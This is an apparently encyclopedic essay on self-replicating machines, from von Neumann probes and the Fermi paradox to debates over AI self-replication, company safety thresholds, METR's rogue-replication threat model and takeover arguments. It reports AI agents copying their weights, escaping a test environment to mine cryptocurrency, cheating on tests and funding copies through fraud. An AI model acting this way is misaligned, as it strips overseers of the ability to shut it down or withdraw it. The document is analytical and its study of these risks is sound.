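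Growth continues after this point, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. Because the number of reachable stars rises with the cube of time, it doubles whenever the time since launch increases by 26 per cent. At year 1,600 the next doubling takes about 400 years, and at year 8,000 it takes about 2,100. The Galaxy is a fairly flat disc, roughly 1,000 light years thick. Barlow notes that once a population has spread across that thickness it can only spread sideways, so its territory then grows with the square of time.

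Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, makes the same point without figures for stars or ships. Every settlement takes up space, so most new ones are soon surrounded by older ones. Along a single line, only the settlement at the end has empty land beside it, and there is room for only one successor, however many it produces. In three dimensions there is more room at the edge, but never enough for the number of settlements to keep doubling.

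The geometric-growth scenario therefore holds on a planet but not across a galaxy. A replicator could keep doubling within each new system until the system was full, but the number of colonised systems would grow much more slowly.

### How long it would take to fill the Galaxy

Even without constant doubling, a steadily advancing front could cross the Galaxy in a small fraction of its lifetime. Wiley cites estimates from 1975 to 1981 that range from 4 million to 300 million years, while the Galaxy is more than 10 billion years old.

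The speed of the front depends on how far the ships go before they stop, and how long they spend building. Barlow gives the formula

v_front = h / (T + h/v)

where h is the length of each hop in light years, T is the number of years spent building at each stop, and v is again the speed of the ships. With hops of 100 light years, 1,000 years of building and ships at 1 per cent of the speed of light, each hop takes 10,000 years of travel and 1,000 of work. The front advances at ten elevenths of the ships' speed. Ships ten times as fast would do no better if they stopped every 10 light years, because they would spend most of their time building.

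Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, gives a time close to Barlow's, although he assumes much smaller probes. Vallstrom's figure is the shortest in the table, because he assumes fast ships, a start near the centre of the Galaxy and very little time spent building. The figure for Freitas's probe comes from applying Barlow's formula to hops of six light years.

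| Estimate | Speed of ships | Time at each stop | Time to fill or cross the Galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallstrom | 10% of light speed | Very little | 500,000 years |
| Barlow | 1% | 1,000 years | About 10 million years |
| Ivliev | 1% | Not counted | About 10 million years |
| Freitas's probe | 12% | 1,000 years | About 18 million years |

Tipler estimated that colonising the Galaxy would take 300 million years. Crossing a disc 100,000 light years wide in that time requires an average speed of about 100 kilometres a second, roughly six times that of the Voyager 1 spacecraft. He could use a cautious estimate because his argument only required the time to be much shorter than the age of the Galaxy.

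The estimates agree better than they seem to, because most of the differences come from the assumed speed and length of the stops. They all assume that a probe can build a working copy of itself from whatever it finds at its destination, and none of these times applies if it cannot. For comparison, Barlow cites a study in which probes that travelled at a tenth of the speed of light but did not replicate took about 100 million years.

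*Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, extended the argument to other galaxies. In their plan, self-copying machines take Mercury apart over about three decades and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The title refers to the energy needed for the launch, about as much as the Sun gives off in six hours. Probes would leave directly for millions of galaxies and multiply only after they arrived, so the doubling would happen first on Mercury and then inside each new galaxy. Because the universe is expanding, galaxies beyond a certain distance move away too fast for any probe to catch them.

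### What exists so far

In 2026 Elon Musk described Tesla's Optimus robots as a von Neumann probe. His companies are also planning some of the industry such a machine would need. Ivliev describes a chip factory in Austin, Texas, that SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced in March 2026, with about 80 per cent of its output intended for orbit. In June SpaceX presented a satellite that would work as a small data centre, ahead of an application to launch up to a million of them.

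In the longer term, SpaceX wants to build factories on the Moon to make solar panels and radiators, and an electromagnetic launcher to send AI satellites into deep space. The satellites added each year would use 500 to 1,000 terawatts, at least 25 times as much power as humanity uses now. Ivliev calls these targets commercial ambitions and "not validated engineering outcomes".

In these plans the Moon supplies the panels and radiators, which are bulky and fairly simple, and Texas supplies the chips. That would be a sensible way to build satellites, but it is not replication. In 2021 Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein published a similar compromise, a concept for a probe that would copy about 70 per cent of its own mass and bring its microchips and solar cells from home. The probes could never outnumber the sets of chips that the first one carried.

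Nobody has built a self-replicating machine for use in space. Ivliev guesses that self-extending industry in space is 50 to 200 years away, and calls the estimate heuristic. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, is more optimistic and considers self-replication a near-term technology that people might develop before they can travel to other stars.

### Tipler's test and Sagan's reply

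If probes can fill the Galaxy in millions of years, and other civilisations have had billions, their probes ought to be here. This is a version of the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who reportedly asked over lunch where everybody was. Michael Hart argued in 1975 that the absence of visitors was evidence against such civilisations. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) notes that Hart had even allowed for a pause to found a colony after each leap.

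Tipler added von Neumann's machines to the argument in a 1980 paper called "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist". He argued that any species able to communicate between stars would eventually develop a self-replicating constructor and use it to explore, because that would be the cheapest method. Probes from just one such species anywhere in the Galaxy would have reached us by now, and since no probe is here, he concluded that no such species has existed.

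Wiley tries to put a number on the missing probes:

N_r = N_s × f_r × n_r × G_r

N_r is the number of probes that should have reached our Solar System. N_s is the number of star systems ever settled, f_r is the fraction of them that send out replicating probes, n_r is the number of missions each of those sends, and G_r is the fraction of the Galaxy that each mission reaches. His lowest assumptions are 100,000 settled systems, a tenth of which send one mission each, and missions that each reach 1 per cent of the Galaxy. These give 100 probes, while his highest assumptions give 100 billion.

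Even with pessimistic assumptions about probes, the formula gives a large number of them if civilisations are common. It is not evidence that they are, because Wiley took the number of settled systems from a range of published opinions. If the true number is zero, the formula's result is also zero.

Tipler's inference that aliens would do what they are able to do is also open to doubt. *Physics Today* printed several replies to him in 1982, including one from Ornstein. Another correspondent compared theories about alien societies to Aristotle's physics, because both were based on too little data.

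Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that Tipler's reasoning led to an absurd conclusion, because probes that multiplied without restraint would turn the mass of the Galaxy into more probes in about two million years. They argued that any civilisation wise enough to build such a machine would see the danger to itself and choose not to build one, and would destroy any it found.

The two-million-year figure is hard to defend. Probes starting at one edge of the Galaxy would have to advance at an average of a twentieth of the speed of light, more than five times as fast as Barlow's front. Most of the Galaxy's ordinary matter is also hydrogen and helium inside stars, where no mining robot could reach it. But the danger does not depend on this figure, because probes could destroy a civilisation by consuming its planets, even if they left the stars intact.

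A greater weakness of this explanation is that it requires every civilisation to be prudent. If a thousand civilisations could build the machines and 999 refused, the remaining one could still fill the Galaxy with them.

Tipler had already considered runaway copying in his 1980 paper. He argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can design a machine so that a faulty copy does not work at all. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough, meaning a number calculated from the plans that changes if the plans do. He also compares the copying of probes with cell division in the human body. Filling the Galaxy would take about 100 billion copies, while a body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. He concludes that the risk of a "cancer" among all the probes in a galaxy would be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk.

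This conclusion holds only if each act of copying is as safe as a cell division, which nobody can know about a machine that does not exist. Unlike a tumour, which dies with the patient, a runaway line of probes could continue to other stars.

Wiley's second reply is that an advanced probe would be at least as intelligent as a person and would notice if one of its offspring were dangerously abnormal. He writes that if we cannot imagine wise human explorers deciding to devour the Galaxy, we should not expect it of the probes. Noticing abnormal offspring would help against accidental changes, but not if the first probe's makers had given it a goal they would later regret, because its copies would be working as designed.

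### Copying errors and safeguards

Errors could also explain the missing probes if they made copies fail instead of run wild. Freitas expected a factory to make ships until its defects became fatal, perhaps after 5,000 years. To protect its plans, the factory would store six copies, three nearby and three buried on the far side of the moon. When its computers retrieved information, they would compare two copies and use a third to resolve any difference.

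A line of probes can survive many failures if each probe makes enough copies of itself. If each factory sends out ten ships and eight fail, the number of factories still doubles each generation. If nine fail, the number stays the same, and a run of bad luck can end the line. Geoffrey Landis proposed in 1998 that settlement might stall in this way, because some colonies would lose interest in founding others, leaving large parts of the Galaxy empty. Barlow thinks this unlikely for probes that stay in contact, since they would detect the gaps and send more ships to fill them.

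Barlow's scheme includes safeguards against uncontrolled replication. Each colony would send out only about ten probes that can reproduce, and would visit the other nearby stars with simpler probes that cannot. He estimates that this would cut the number of full replications about a thousandfold. The first colonies would also ask Earth every hundred years whether to continue. If a thousand years passed without a positive answer, they would order all the other colonies to stop building probes.

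Waiting for permission to expand is safer than relying on an order to stop, because growth ends if people die out or lose interest. It still depends on the colonies obeying. One altered line of machines that no longer waited for permission could keep spreading on its own, and an order to stop would take 10,000 years to reach a colony 10,000 light years away.

### Probes that prey on other probes

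Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that some probes might become predators that used other probes as raw material. A finished machine is a richer source of parts than an asteroid. The predators would multiply, their prey would become scarce, and exploration might stop in one part of the Galaxy while the machines hunted one another.

Wiley objects that the predators could not catch up. They could attack only inside planetary systems, since intercepting a ship travelling between stars at a tenth of the speed of light would be extremely difficult. By the time the first predator appeared, the original probes would already be moving away from it in all directions. It would have to stop and build copies as they did, so its territory would spread no faster than theirs and would always be smaller.

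That protects the probes at the front but not the ones behind it. Predators could in principle clear the whole region behind the front, and any front that passed the Sun would have passed it long ago. The puzzle would remain, though, because the predators would then be here instead. They would be missing too only if they had starved after eating everything else, as the last of Dneprov's metal crabs was about to do. If the predators hunted living things, as the machines in Saberhagen's stories do, the survival of life on Earth for billions of years would also need explaining.

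### The odds of surviving many dangers

Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, proposes that no single obstacle stops civilisations. They face one threat after another, and few survive them all. He borrows a formula that Alfred Lotka published in 1926 for the number of papers that scientists write:

f(n) = C / n^a

Here f(n) is the share of scientists who have published n papers. With C at 0.6 and a at 2, close to the values Lotka found, 60 per cent have published one paper and 0.6 per cent have published ten. Peacock suggests that the number of threats a species survives follows a similar pattern, since each threat, like each paper, ends in success or failure. He thinks the same would apply to von Neumann probes. They might multiply geometrically in good conditions, but accidents would limit how far they spread.

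On these figures, the formula predicts too many survivors to explain why no probes have been seen. The shares of species that survive at least 100 threats add up to about 0.6 per cent, or some 6,000 in a million, and Tipler's argument needs only one. A steeper curve would leave fewer survivors, but Peacock has no data on species or probes from which to choose it.

Probes also differ from scientists because they can replace their losses. An accident that destroyed a thousand of them would not affect a thousand others near different stars. Peacock accepts that a probe could still spread widely, and concludes only that it is "by no means a given" that we should have seen one by now.

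### Restraint and quiet expansion

Vallstrom thinks advanced societies and AI systems may have no use for a galaxy. Studies of human well-being often find that it rises with the logarithm of income, so each tenfold increase in income adds about the same amount of well-being. If a civilisation benefited from stars in the same way, going from one star to ten would be worth as much as going from ten billion to a hundred billion. He adds that evolution tends to favour cooperation, especially among the wealthy, so old and rich societies might be reluctant to disturb others for so little gain.

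This is a good reason for a mind with human-like interests to stop expanding, but it would not restrain a mind that values the billionth copy as much as the first. Selection also favours expansion, because societies that stop leave the unclaimed stars to any that continue.

Ivliev reports a related suggestion by the astronomer Sergey Popov, that rational AI advisers would talk civilisations out of expansion because its real motives are prestige and romance. Ivliev replies that backups are a perfectly rational motive. If p is the chance of a disaster that destroys a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value it puts on surviving, and c is the cost of sending copies elsewhere, it should send them when

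p × V > c

He argues that c would be tiny. A 10-kilogram probe at 1 per cent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a large power station generates in half a day. But 10 kilograms is very little for a machine that has to start an industry. Freitas's seed weighed 443 tons, and accelerating it to the same speed would take about a week of the world's electricity, not counting the engine, the fuel or the energy needed to slow down. A civilisation with much more energy than ours could still do it.

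Ivliev's own explanation is the "quiet expansion filter". He thinks no long-lived civilisation within reach of us ever achieved self-extending industry in space, because at least some that did would have sent probes. He also expects successful expansion to be inconspicuous, with small machines that copy themselves slowly and use little power.

The second part weakens the evidence for the first, because if probes are hard to see, not having seen any is a poor reason to conclude that nobody sent them. Ivliev recognises this and calls for careful searches of places where a small object could last for millions of years. He prefers the explanation that nobody came, since the alternatives require every civilisation to hide or hold back.

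### Probes that nobody has noticed

People have searched very little of the Solar System for small machines. Freitas and Valdes photographed two regions near the Moon's orbit where objects can stay for a long time, and other researchers have proposed searching detailed pictures of the Moon. No spacecraft has taken close photographs of Jupiter's small outer moons, the kind of place where Freitas's factory would have dug its pit. Barlow estimates that a factory and 10,000 probes would use up at most a handful of minor planets and comets, so we might not notice that they were gone.

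Ellery argues that even mined asteroids would be hard to tell from natural ones, and he considers the Moon a better place to look. A visiting probe would need power for its factories, and he thinks it could build nuclear reactors from lunar materials, similar to Magnox, an early British type. The reactors would leave unusual ratios of thorium to certain isotopes of neodymium or barium, which chemists could detect long after the machinery had gone. He also suggests that a probe might have buried a gift for us near valuable ores in return for what it took, and that the obvious choice would be a universal constructor.

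The idea of a gift is a guess about how an unknown machine would behave, but the search for reactor waste is a proper test, because it could succeed or fail whatever the machine's motives were. A negative result would rule out only visitors that built reactors in the places sampled.

None of this can explain why we haven't seen the replicator in the geometric-growth scenario. A machine that used every planet it reached would have consumed the Earth and the asteroids. Because they still exist, the evidence that no such machine has reached our Solar System is overwhelming. There is only slight evidence against the presence of a few quiet replicators.

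### What the silence implies for a machine mind made on Earth

The missing probes might seem to show that machine minds do not multiply and spread. They show this only if there were other civilisations to build such minds. Suppose N civilisations arose early enough and near enough to affect us, and each had a chance q of producing a replicator that filled the Galaxy. If their fates were independent, the chance of finding no replicators is

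(1 − q)^N

If each of a thousand civilisations had an independent 1 per cent chance of releasing replicators that we would see, the chance of seeing none would be about one in 23,000. Seeing none would then be strong evidence that the chance per civilisation is lower. With only ten civilisations, the chance of seeing none would be about 90 per cent, so their absence would be very weak evidence. If there were no other civilisations, the chance for each could be as high as 100 per cent and we would still see nothing. Nobody knows how many civilisations there are, so nobody can work out the chance for each from the absence of replicators.

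Ivliev also discusses the astronomer Michael Garrett's proposal that AI destroys civilisations before they settle a second planet. That could explain why we have seen no aliens, but an AI that replaced its makers and could copy itself would still exist, with a planet's resources and perhaps a reason to expand. The proposal explains why we have seen neither aliens nor machines only if such AIs also destroy themselves or do not expand.

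A self-replicating AI could do everything the scenario describes on one planet without leaving it, and astronomers have no way to count the planets where that has happened. A replicator confined to its own planetary system would be equally hard to detect unless it used a large part of its star's light. According to Ivliev, searches for galaxies full of such stars have found no obvious examples, but they would have missed anything on a smaller scale. The lack of detections therefore does not show that the Moon and Mars are safe from a machine built on Earth, which could reach them without solving the problems of interstellar flight.

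Our own survival is weaker evidence against greedy replicators than it appears, because we would not exist if one had arrived first. Robin Hanson and his colleagues use this reasoning in their "grabby aliens" model, in which expanding civilisations take over everything they reach, so new ones can arise only where none has yet arrived. Looking at other galaxies partly avoids the problem. Universe Today's *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life* describes a model in which self-copying probes spread from galaxy to galaxy like an infection, while the expansion of the universe carries the galaxies apart. Kipping, an astronomer, argues that if probes can cross the Milky Way in a few million years, they should be able to reach other galaxies too. An explanation for why we have seen none would then have to cover many galaxies besides our own.

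Distance limits how much warning we could expect. If a replicator set out from a galaxy a million light years away at half the speed of light, we could see signs of it a million years before it arrived. If it travelled at nine tenths of the speed of light, we would have about 110,000 years of warning.

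## How the scenario is used in debates on catastrophic risk

In April 2000 *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long warning about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that these technologies were more dangerous than earlier ones, and in a new way, because their products could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a single robot might become a great many. Replies to the article anticipated much of the present argument about AI.

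### Joy and his critics

Nuclear weapons require rare materials, closely guarded information and large facilities, so few groups can build them. Joy feared that the new technologies would require only knowledge. If a replicator makes its own copies, whoever releases it needs no factory, and the number released hardly matters. A small group or a careless laboratory could then do as much damage as a state. Joy thought that intelligent robots might exist by 2030, and that a robot species would then be only "a small step" away.

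He also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected competing robot industries to push the price of matter, energy and space beyond what people could afford. Moravec compared people to the South American marsupials that vanished after North American mammals arrived. Many palaeontologists now think that the large marsupial-like predators had mostly died out before then. The economic argument does not depend on the comparison, and Hanson had already made a similar argument about uploads.

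Joy was much less worried about software. He had worked on computer networks for 25 years and regarded runaway copying on them as a nuisance that could at worst disable a machine or a network. His view was reasonable for programs that could not plan, but it left out software that can, which now causes most of the concern.

Drexler had proposed defending against dangerous replicators with other tiny machines that would act as an immune system for the living world. Joy rejected this because such a system might itself attack the living world. He wanted people to give up certain kinds of research, which he called "relinquishment". His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by an international ban in 1972. But the Soviet Union signed that ban and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for about twenty years. With replicators, a single violation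 of this kind might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had alarmed Joy, agreed that the dangers were real. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) objected to giving up whole fields, because less responsible people would continue the work underground. His test case was computer viruses, which people had once feared would destroy the networks they spread through. He estimated that defences had kept the damage below a thousandth of the benefit of computers. He expected people to respond far more vigorously to replicators that could kill.

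Kurzweil's example of computer viruses is encouraging about software, but defenders learned to stop those viruses over many outbreaks. They might not get a second chance with a replicator that ate plants.

Kurzweil supported narrower limits. One was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, founded by Drexler, against building machines that can replicate in a natural environment. Another was Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which replicators must get their plans from a secure central server instead of carrying them. A company has similar control over an AI agent that depends on its language model, but not over one that carries its own weights.

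Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, complained that Joy had left society out. They recalled that futurists in the 1950s had expected a nuclear power plant in every home, before protests, accidents and regulation greatly slowed the industry. They also mocked the habit of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as though every step after the first were trivial. Joy, for example, had gone from a small protein fragment that copies itself to a species of robots.

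Brown and Duguid's point about skipped steps still holds, since no machine can yet make a complete copy of itself from raw materials, even with human help. Their confidence that robots could not learn in any significant way has held up badly. The nuclear comparison also fits software poorly, because inspectors can visit a power plant, whereas people can copy a model's weights without anyone noticing.

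Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that people could judge in advance which technologies to give up when they still could not agree whether cars had been a good thing. The Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* also quotes his objection that faster chips would not necessarily be smarter, let alone copy themselves. He was right that speed alone would not be enough, but faster chips have since helped researchers train smarter models that can copy themselves.

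### Drexler's retreat

By 2004 grey goo had become an embarrassment to nanotechnology researchers. The Prince of Wales had asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, to examine the field's risks, and newspapers had played up the story. That July the Royal Society concluded that self-replicating machines were too far off to concern regulators.

In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) said he wished he had chosen a less catchy name than "grey goo". He thought the idea would have attracted less attention if he had called it "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He had described the worst case in 1986 because he feared that people would be too dazzled by the benefits of nanotechnology to consider the risks. He had not expected swarms of tiny robots to become the public's main idea of the field.

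Drexler and Chris Phoenix had just argued, in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", that a useful factory does not need to carry its own plans, find its own fuel or move about. It can sit on a desk, receive purified chemicals and instructions from outside, and make the parts for another factory. Such a machine would be simpler and more efficient than a free-living replicator, so manufacturers would have no reason to build the replicator. Runaway replication would therefore require someone to build a free-living replicator deliberately, which would be difficult.

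The paper's argument allows for geometric growth. Desktop factories could keep doubling in number as long as people supplied them with chemicals, but people could stop the growth by cutting off the supply.

The argument that no business needs self-replicating machines is persuasive about accidents but much less so about malice, since people have written many computer viruses that no business needed. Drexler accepted that the laws of physics allow runaway replication, but he thought the chief danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technology while competing for money and military advantage.

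His reassurance applies much less to software. Manufacturers would have to make a deliberate effort to build a free-living nanomachine, but AI companies copy their models every day to serve more customers. Customers also pay for the abilities a model needs to replicate, such as renting servers, installing programs and working out why something has failed. A copy of a program does not need a special bath of chemicals, because the world already contains billions of computers.

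Someone or something still has to decide to start the copying. In Drexler's account, a person would make that decision, but an AI agent might make it while pursuing some other aim, as Omohundro expected of his chess-playing robot.

### A red line in Beijing

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, produced at a March 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, lists things that no AI should be able to do. The first is to replicate or improve itself without people's express approval and help. This rule also covers building a different AI of similar or greater ability. The other red lines concern seeking power, helping to develop weapons, carrying out serious cyberattacks and deceiving developers or regulators. According to *AI Safety in China #13*, 24 experts signed the statement, among them the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and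 Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs.

Self-replication matters in debates on catastrophic risk mainly because it could make other mistakes permanent. A company that discovers a dangerous fault in its model can normally withdraw the model, but only if it knows where every copy is running. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, warned that a rogue AI might soon copy itself to thousands of computers around the world, after which nobody would be able to shut it down.

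The red line on self-replication is hard to place, even though replication seems easier to test for than deception, since a copy is either running or not. When the Fudan team's systems copied themselves, researchers had asked most of them to do it and had provided the target computer, so the copying had both human approval and assistance. Yet a system that can follow such an instruction might also copy itself without one. Several models whose weights anyone can download have probably crossed the red line if it covers the ability to replicate, but there is much less evidence that any have crossed it if it covers only replication without permission.

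The signatories wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above a certain size, and to let countries sell AI abroad only if their own rules met a common standard. Developers would have to demonstrate that their systems could not cross the lines. The signatories also asked developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

The statement has no legal force. The European Union's AI Act, which became law later in 2024, mentions models that copy themselves in an explanatory passage about possible risks but does not specifically ban them.

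### Thresholds that companies set and moved

AI companies had begun to write similar limits into their safety policies. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which early signs of autonomous replication would trigger stricter safeguards. In October 2024 it replaced that trigger with a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing but not automatically require the stricter safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework listed replication as a research topic, outside the categories whose thresholds determine what safeguards a model needs before release.

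Anthropic records two more revisions in 2025. In March it added a threshold for models that could help moderately well-funded states to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its main security standard was meant to stop. The exclusion is relevant to replication because an employee who leaks a model's weights puts a copy outside the company without the model having to escape.

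In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it described as a voluntary framework. Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* reports that this version no longer treats replication as a threshold, and that Anthropic also dropped its binding promise to halt development if safety measures fell behind. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organised around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and provides for outside review.

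The website Live in the Future argues that the companies relaxed their rules as their models became better at replicating, but the dates do not fit well. Anthropic's switch to a checkpoint and OpenAI's reclassification both came before May 2025, when the model with the website's starting score of 6 per cent appeared. The later changes may still have been unwise, but the timing does not show that rising scores caused them.

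There is a reasonable case for moving the replication threshold. An AI that can copy itself but do little else is a nuisance, and other thresholds cover the harm that copies might do, such as hacking or helping to make weapons. But those thresholds were designed to measure how dangerous a model is. A company could sensibly want a replication threshold as well, because replication affects whether anyone can withdraw a model once the danger becomes clear.

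No company's policy binds the developers of other models, such as the freely available Qwen models that copied their own weights in Palisade's tests.

### METR's rogue population

In November 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published its "rogue replication" threat model, which describes how a large population of AI agents might survive outside anyone's control. In this scenario, somebody steals a capable model or publishes its weights. Some copies then start working for themselves, because a person told them to or because they were inclined to. They earn money, rent or buy processors, run more copies and spread them over many hidden sites so that the authorities cannot shut them all down.

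METR estimated that a population of self-replicating AIs might grow until it could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. The copies could fund their growth, for example, through a common fraud in which criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier by email to obtain payments. A 5 per cent share of the proceeds would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR found no decisive barrier to replication on this scale, though it was uncertain about many of the steps.

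The money sets a carrying capacity. If nothing else limits the copies, their greatest number is

K = yearly income / yearly cost of running one copy

Suppose the copies earn $200 million a year and rent processors at $2 an hour. A processor then costs about $17,500 a year, so they can afford about 11,400, enough for about 2,850 copies if each needs four. Faster copying would not raise that number, because extra copies would compete for the same victims. If cheaper computing cut the cost of a copy to a tenth, the same income would support about 28,500.

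METR's estimate measures work rather than separate copies, and one copy can do the work of several people if it runs fast enough. The range from thousands to millions therefore shows how much the result depends on income, efficiency and the authorities' response, more than it forecasts an outcome.

The rogue-replication version of *AI 2027* is a separate story in which the population of rogue AIs grows from 100,000 in November 2026 to about a million in early 2027, after a stronger model leaks and replaces most of the older ones. November 2026 has passed without any known population of 100,000 rogue AIs.

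Later work by Palisade and the Toronto team showed that agents could carry out the technical steps in artificial networks, which made METR's assumptions about copying more credible. Live Science mentions a December 2025 report by researchers linked to Alibaba, whose experimental agent got out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. This is a small example of an AI acquiring resources nobody had offered it, although mining cryptocurrency does not involve making copies.

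Zhou and Freeman then described a replicator that would not need an income, because it would run on other people's televisions and ovens. METR's financial limit would no longer apply, and the number of insecure devices would limit growth instead. Running on such devices would also limit how capable each copy could be, since storing one copy of a model with 5 trillion parameters would fill the memory of at least 2,500 boxes like the ones they bought.

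The largest models are therefore likely to stay in data centres, where, as Nolan notes, their developers can more easily monitor them and shut them down. METR now concentrates on what such models might do there. In its *Progress Report* (2025), it set out to assess the near-term risk of losing control of advanced AI across the industry. In 2026 it examined whether AI systems could start "rogue deployments", which are copies that run on their developers' own computers without permission.

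An AI in that position would have little need to spread across the internet. Its weights and the best processors are already in the building, the company pays for the electricity, and a few unauthorised copies could be hard to spot among thousands of legitimate ones. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests a mundane motive, since developers train models to be very aggressive about solving the problems they are given, and extra computing power often helps. METR found that agents often tried to cheat on its hardest tests.

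### Takeover first, multiplication afterwards

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow an AI's goals through training rather than design them, and that the resulting goals are unlikely to match what anybody intended. Like Omohundro, they think almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire matter and energy. They expect that an AI much more intelligent than people would find a way to take both, and that people would die because they were in the way or might build a rival AI.

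Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a story about an AI called Sable, which secretly gets copies of itself onto computers outside the company that made it. Most of its expansion comes later, once people can no longer interfere. They expect a victorious AI to cover the Earth with factories and power plants, possibly heating it until nobody could live there, and to send probes to other stars.

In the geometric-growth scenario, machines win by multiplying, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they would multiply as a result of having already won. The objection that a swarm would be slow, hot or easy to detect is therefore weak against their argument, because a sufficiently clever AI would wait until detection no longer mattered. Tests in which small models copy themselves are also weak evidence for their argument. It depends on whether training really produces goals that would lead an AI to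 act this way, and whether greater intelligence would be enough to defeat everyone else.

Many security specialists think the image of a swarm is a distraction. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, told Live Science that Palisade had built "a worm with a planner attached". Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, ranked AI replication below ransomware, stolen passwords and other familiar attacks, at least for now, and expected criminals to use AI agents to speed these attacks up. Live Science cites a September 2025 study arguing that an agent's aims, persistence and access to tools matter far more than whether it can start another copy.

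Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in testing companies' defences, told the Guardian that researchers often used environments "like soft jelly", Futurism reports. He thought their work was valuable, but expected less alarming results in a business with even moderate monitoring.

These criticisms are good reasons not to treat a worldwide swarm as the most likely near-term disaster. They do not show that replication is harmless, because a criminal who releases a self-copying agent may be unable to recall it, and whether it first escaped by itself matters little to the victims. The worries about data centres and criminals are also compatible, since a model that is secure against theft could still misbehave inside the company.

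People who rank these dangers differently will spend money differently. Somebody who fears criminals will want better-protected computers, and somebody who fears rogue deployments will want AI companies to track what runs on their own processors. Those who agree with Yudkowsky and Soares will consider both measures inadequate and want companies to stop building more powerful models.

### How much comes from fiction

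Sceptics often dismiss the scenario as science fiction, and its defenders have cited plenty of it themselves. Joy named Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle*, in which a new form of ice freezes the oceans; a novel about an engineered plague; and the Borg of *Star Trek*, a collective of part-machine beings. He asked why so many stories about such disasters had not worried him earlier. The Borg, who add people to their collective by force, illustrate the conversion route, for which there is no known method in humans.

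Much of the picture comes from fiction, in which enormous numbers of identical machines act as one and consume everything in their path. The tests with copies of a single model give little support for the idea that the machines would act as one, and Freitas's calculations show that heat and materials would keep them from spreading smoothly and rapidly. Drexler found that a catchy name can keep such a picture in circulation long after its author has changed his mind.

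Other parts of the argument do not depend on fiction. Von Neumann proved that a pattern can build a copy of itself, and if every copy does the same, the number doubles with each round of copying. Experiments have shown that AI agents can install working models on other computers. The claim that cheap copies would lower wages comes from economics, not from *R.U.R.* It may be wrong, but a critic would have to find the mistake in its assumptions about labour, land or ownership.

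Engineering has also influenced fiction. Hogan based a novel on NASA's lunar factory, and several writers borrowed the von Neumann probe. Butler wrote his letter in response to Darwin. A resemblance between a story and an argument does not show which came first, and an idea that appeared first in a story may still be true.

A detailed story can make an outcome seem more likely than it is. Each added event makes the story easier to imagine but less likely to happen as told. If a scenario requires five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a probability of about 33 per cent. Brown and Duguid make this objection with their joke about counting from three to a million. It applies to *AI 2027* and the story of Sable as much as to Joy, although both stories are meant as illustrations, and a disaster could also happen in a way that neither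 describes.

### Proposed defences

The cheapest defence against self-copying software is to make ordinary devices harder to break into, with unique passwords and regular security updates. If owners secured nine tenths of the vulnerable devices, the carrying capacity (the largest possible number of copies) would fall to a tenth, and the remaining targets would be harder to find. But the makers of the cheapest devices often provide no updates, and owners may not notice that a television box has been infected.

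The variety of devices used to offer some protection, because a worm written for one kind would fail on another. An AI that can work out how to use unfamiliar equipment weakens that protection, but defenders can use AI too. Live in the Future reports that Mozilla's AI system found 271 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser in one run. It also advises companies to require a person's approval before an AI agent starts new programs, moves files or opens network connections. That would interrupt copying by a company's own agents, but also make them slower and less useful.

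Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international agreement under which nobody could have more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without monitoring. A model with 5 trillion parameters needs at least 125 processors, so nobody could legally run a copy without inspectors knowing. The rule would not cover a 26-billion-parameter model running on fifteen television boxes, which cost about $825 in total. It would affect small replicators mainly by slowing the development of the large models from which small ones often learn.

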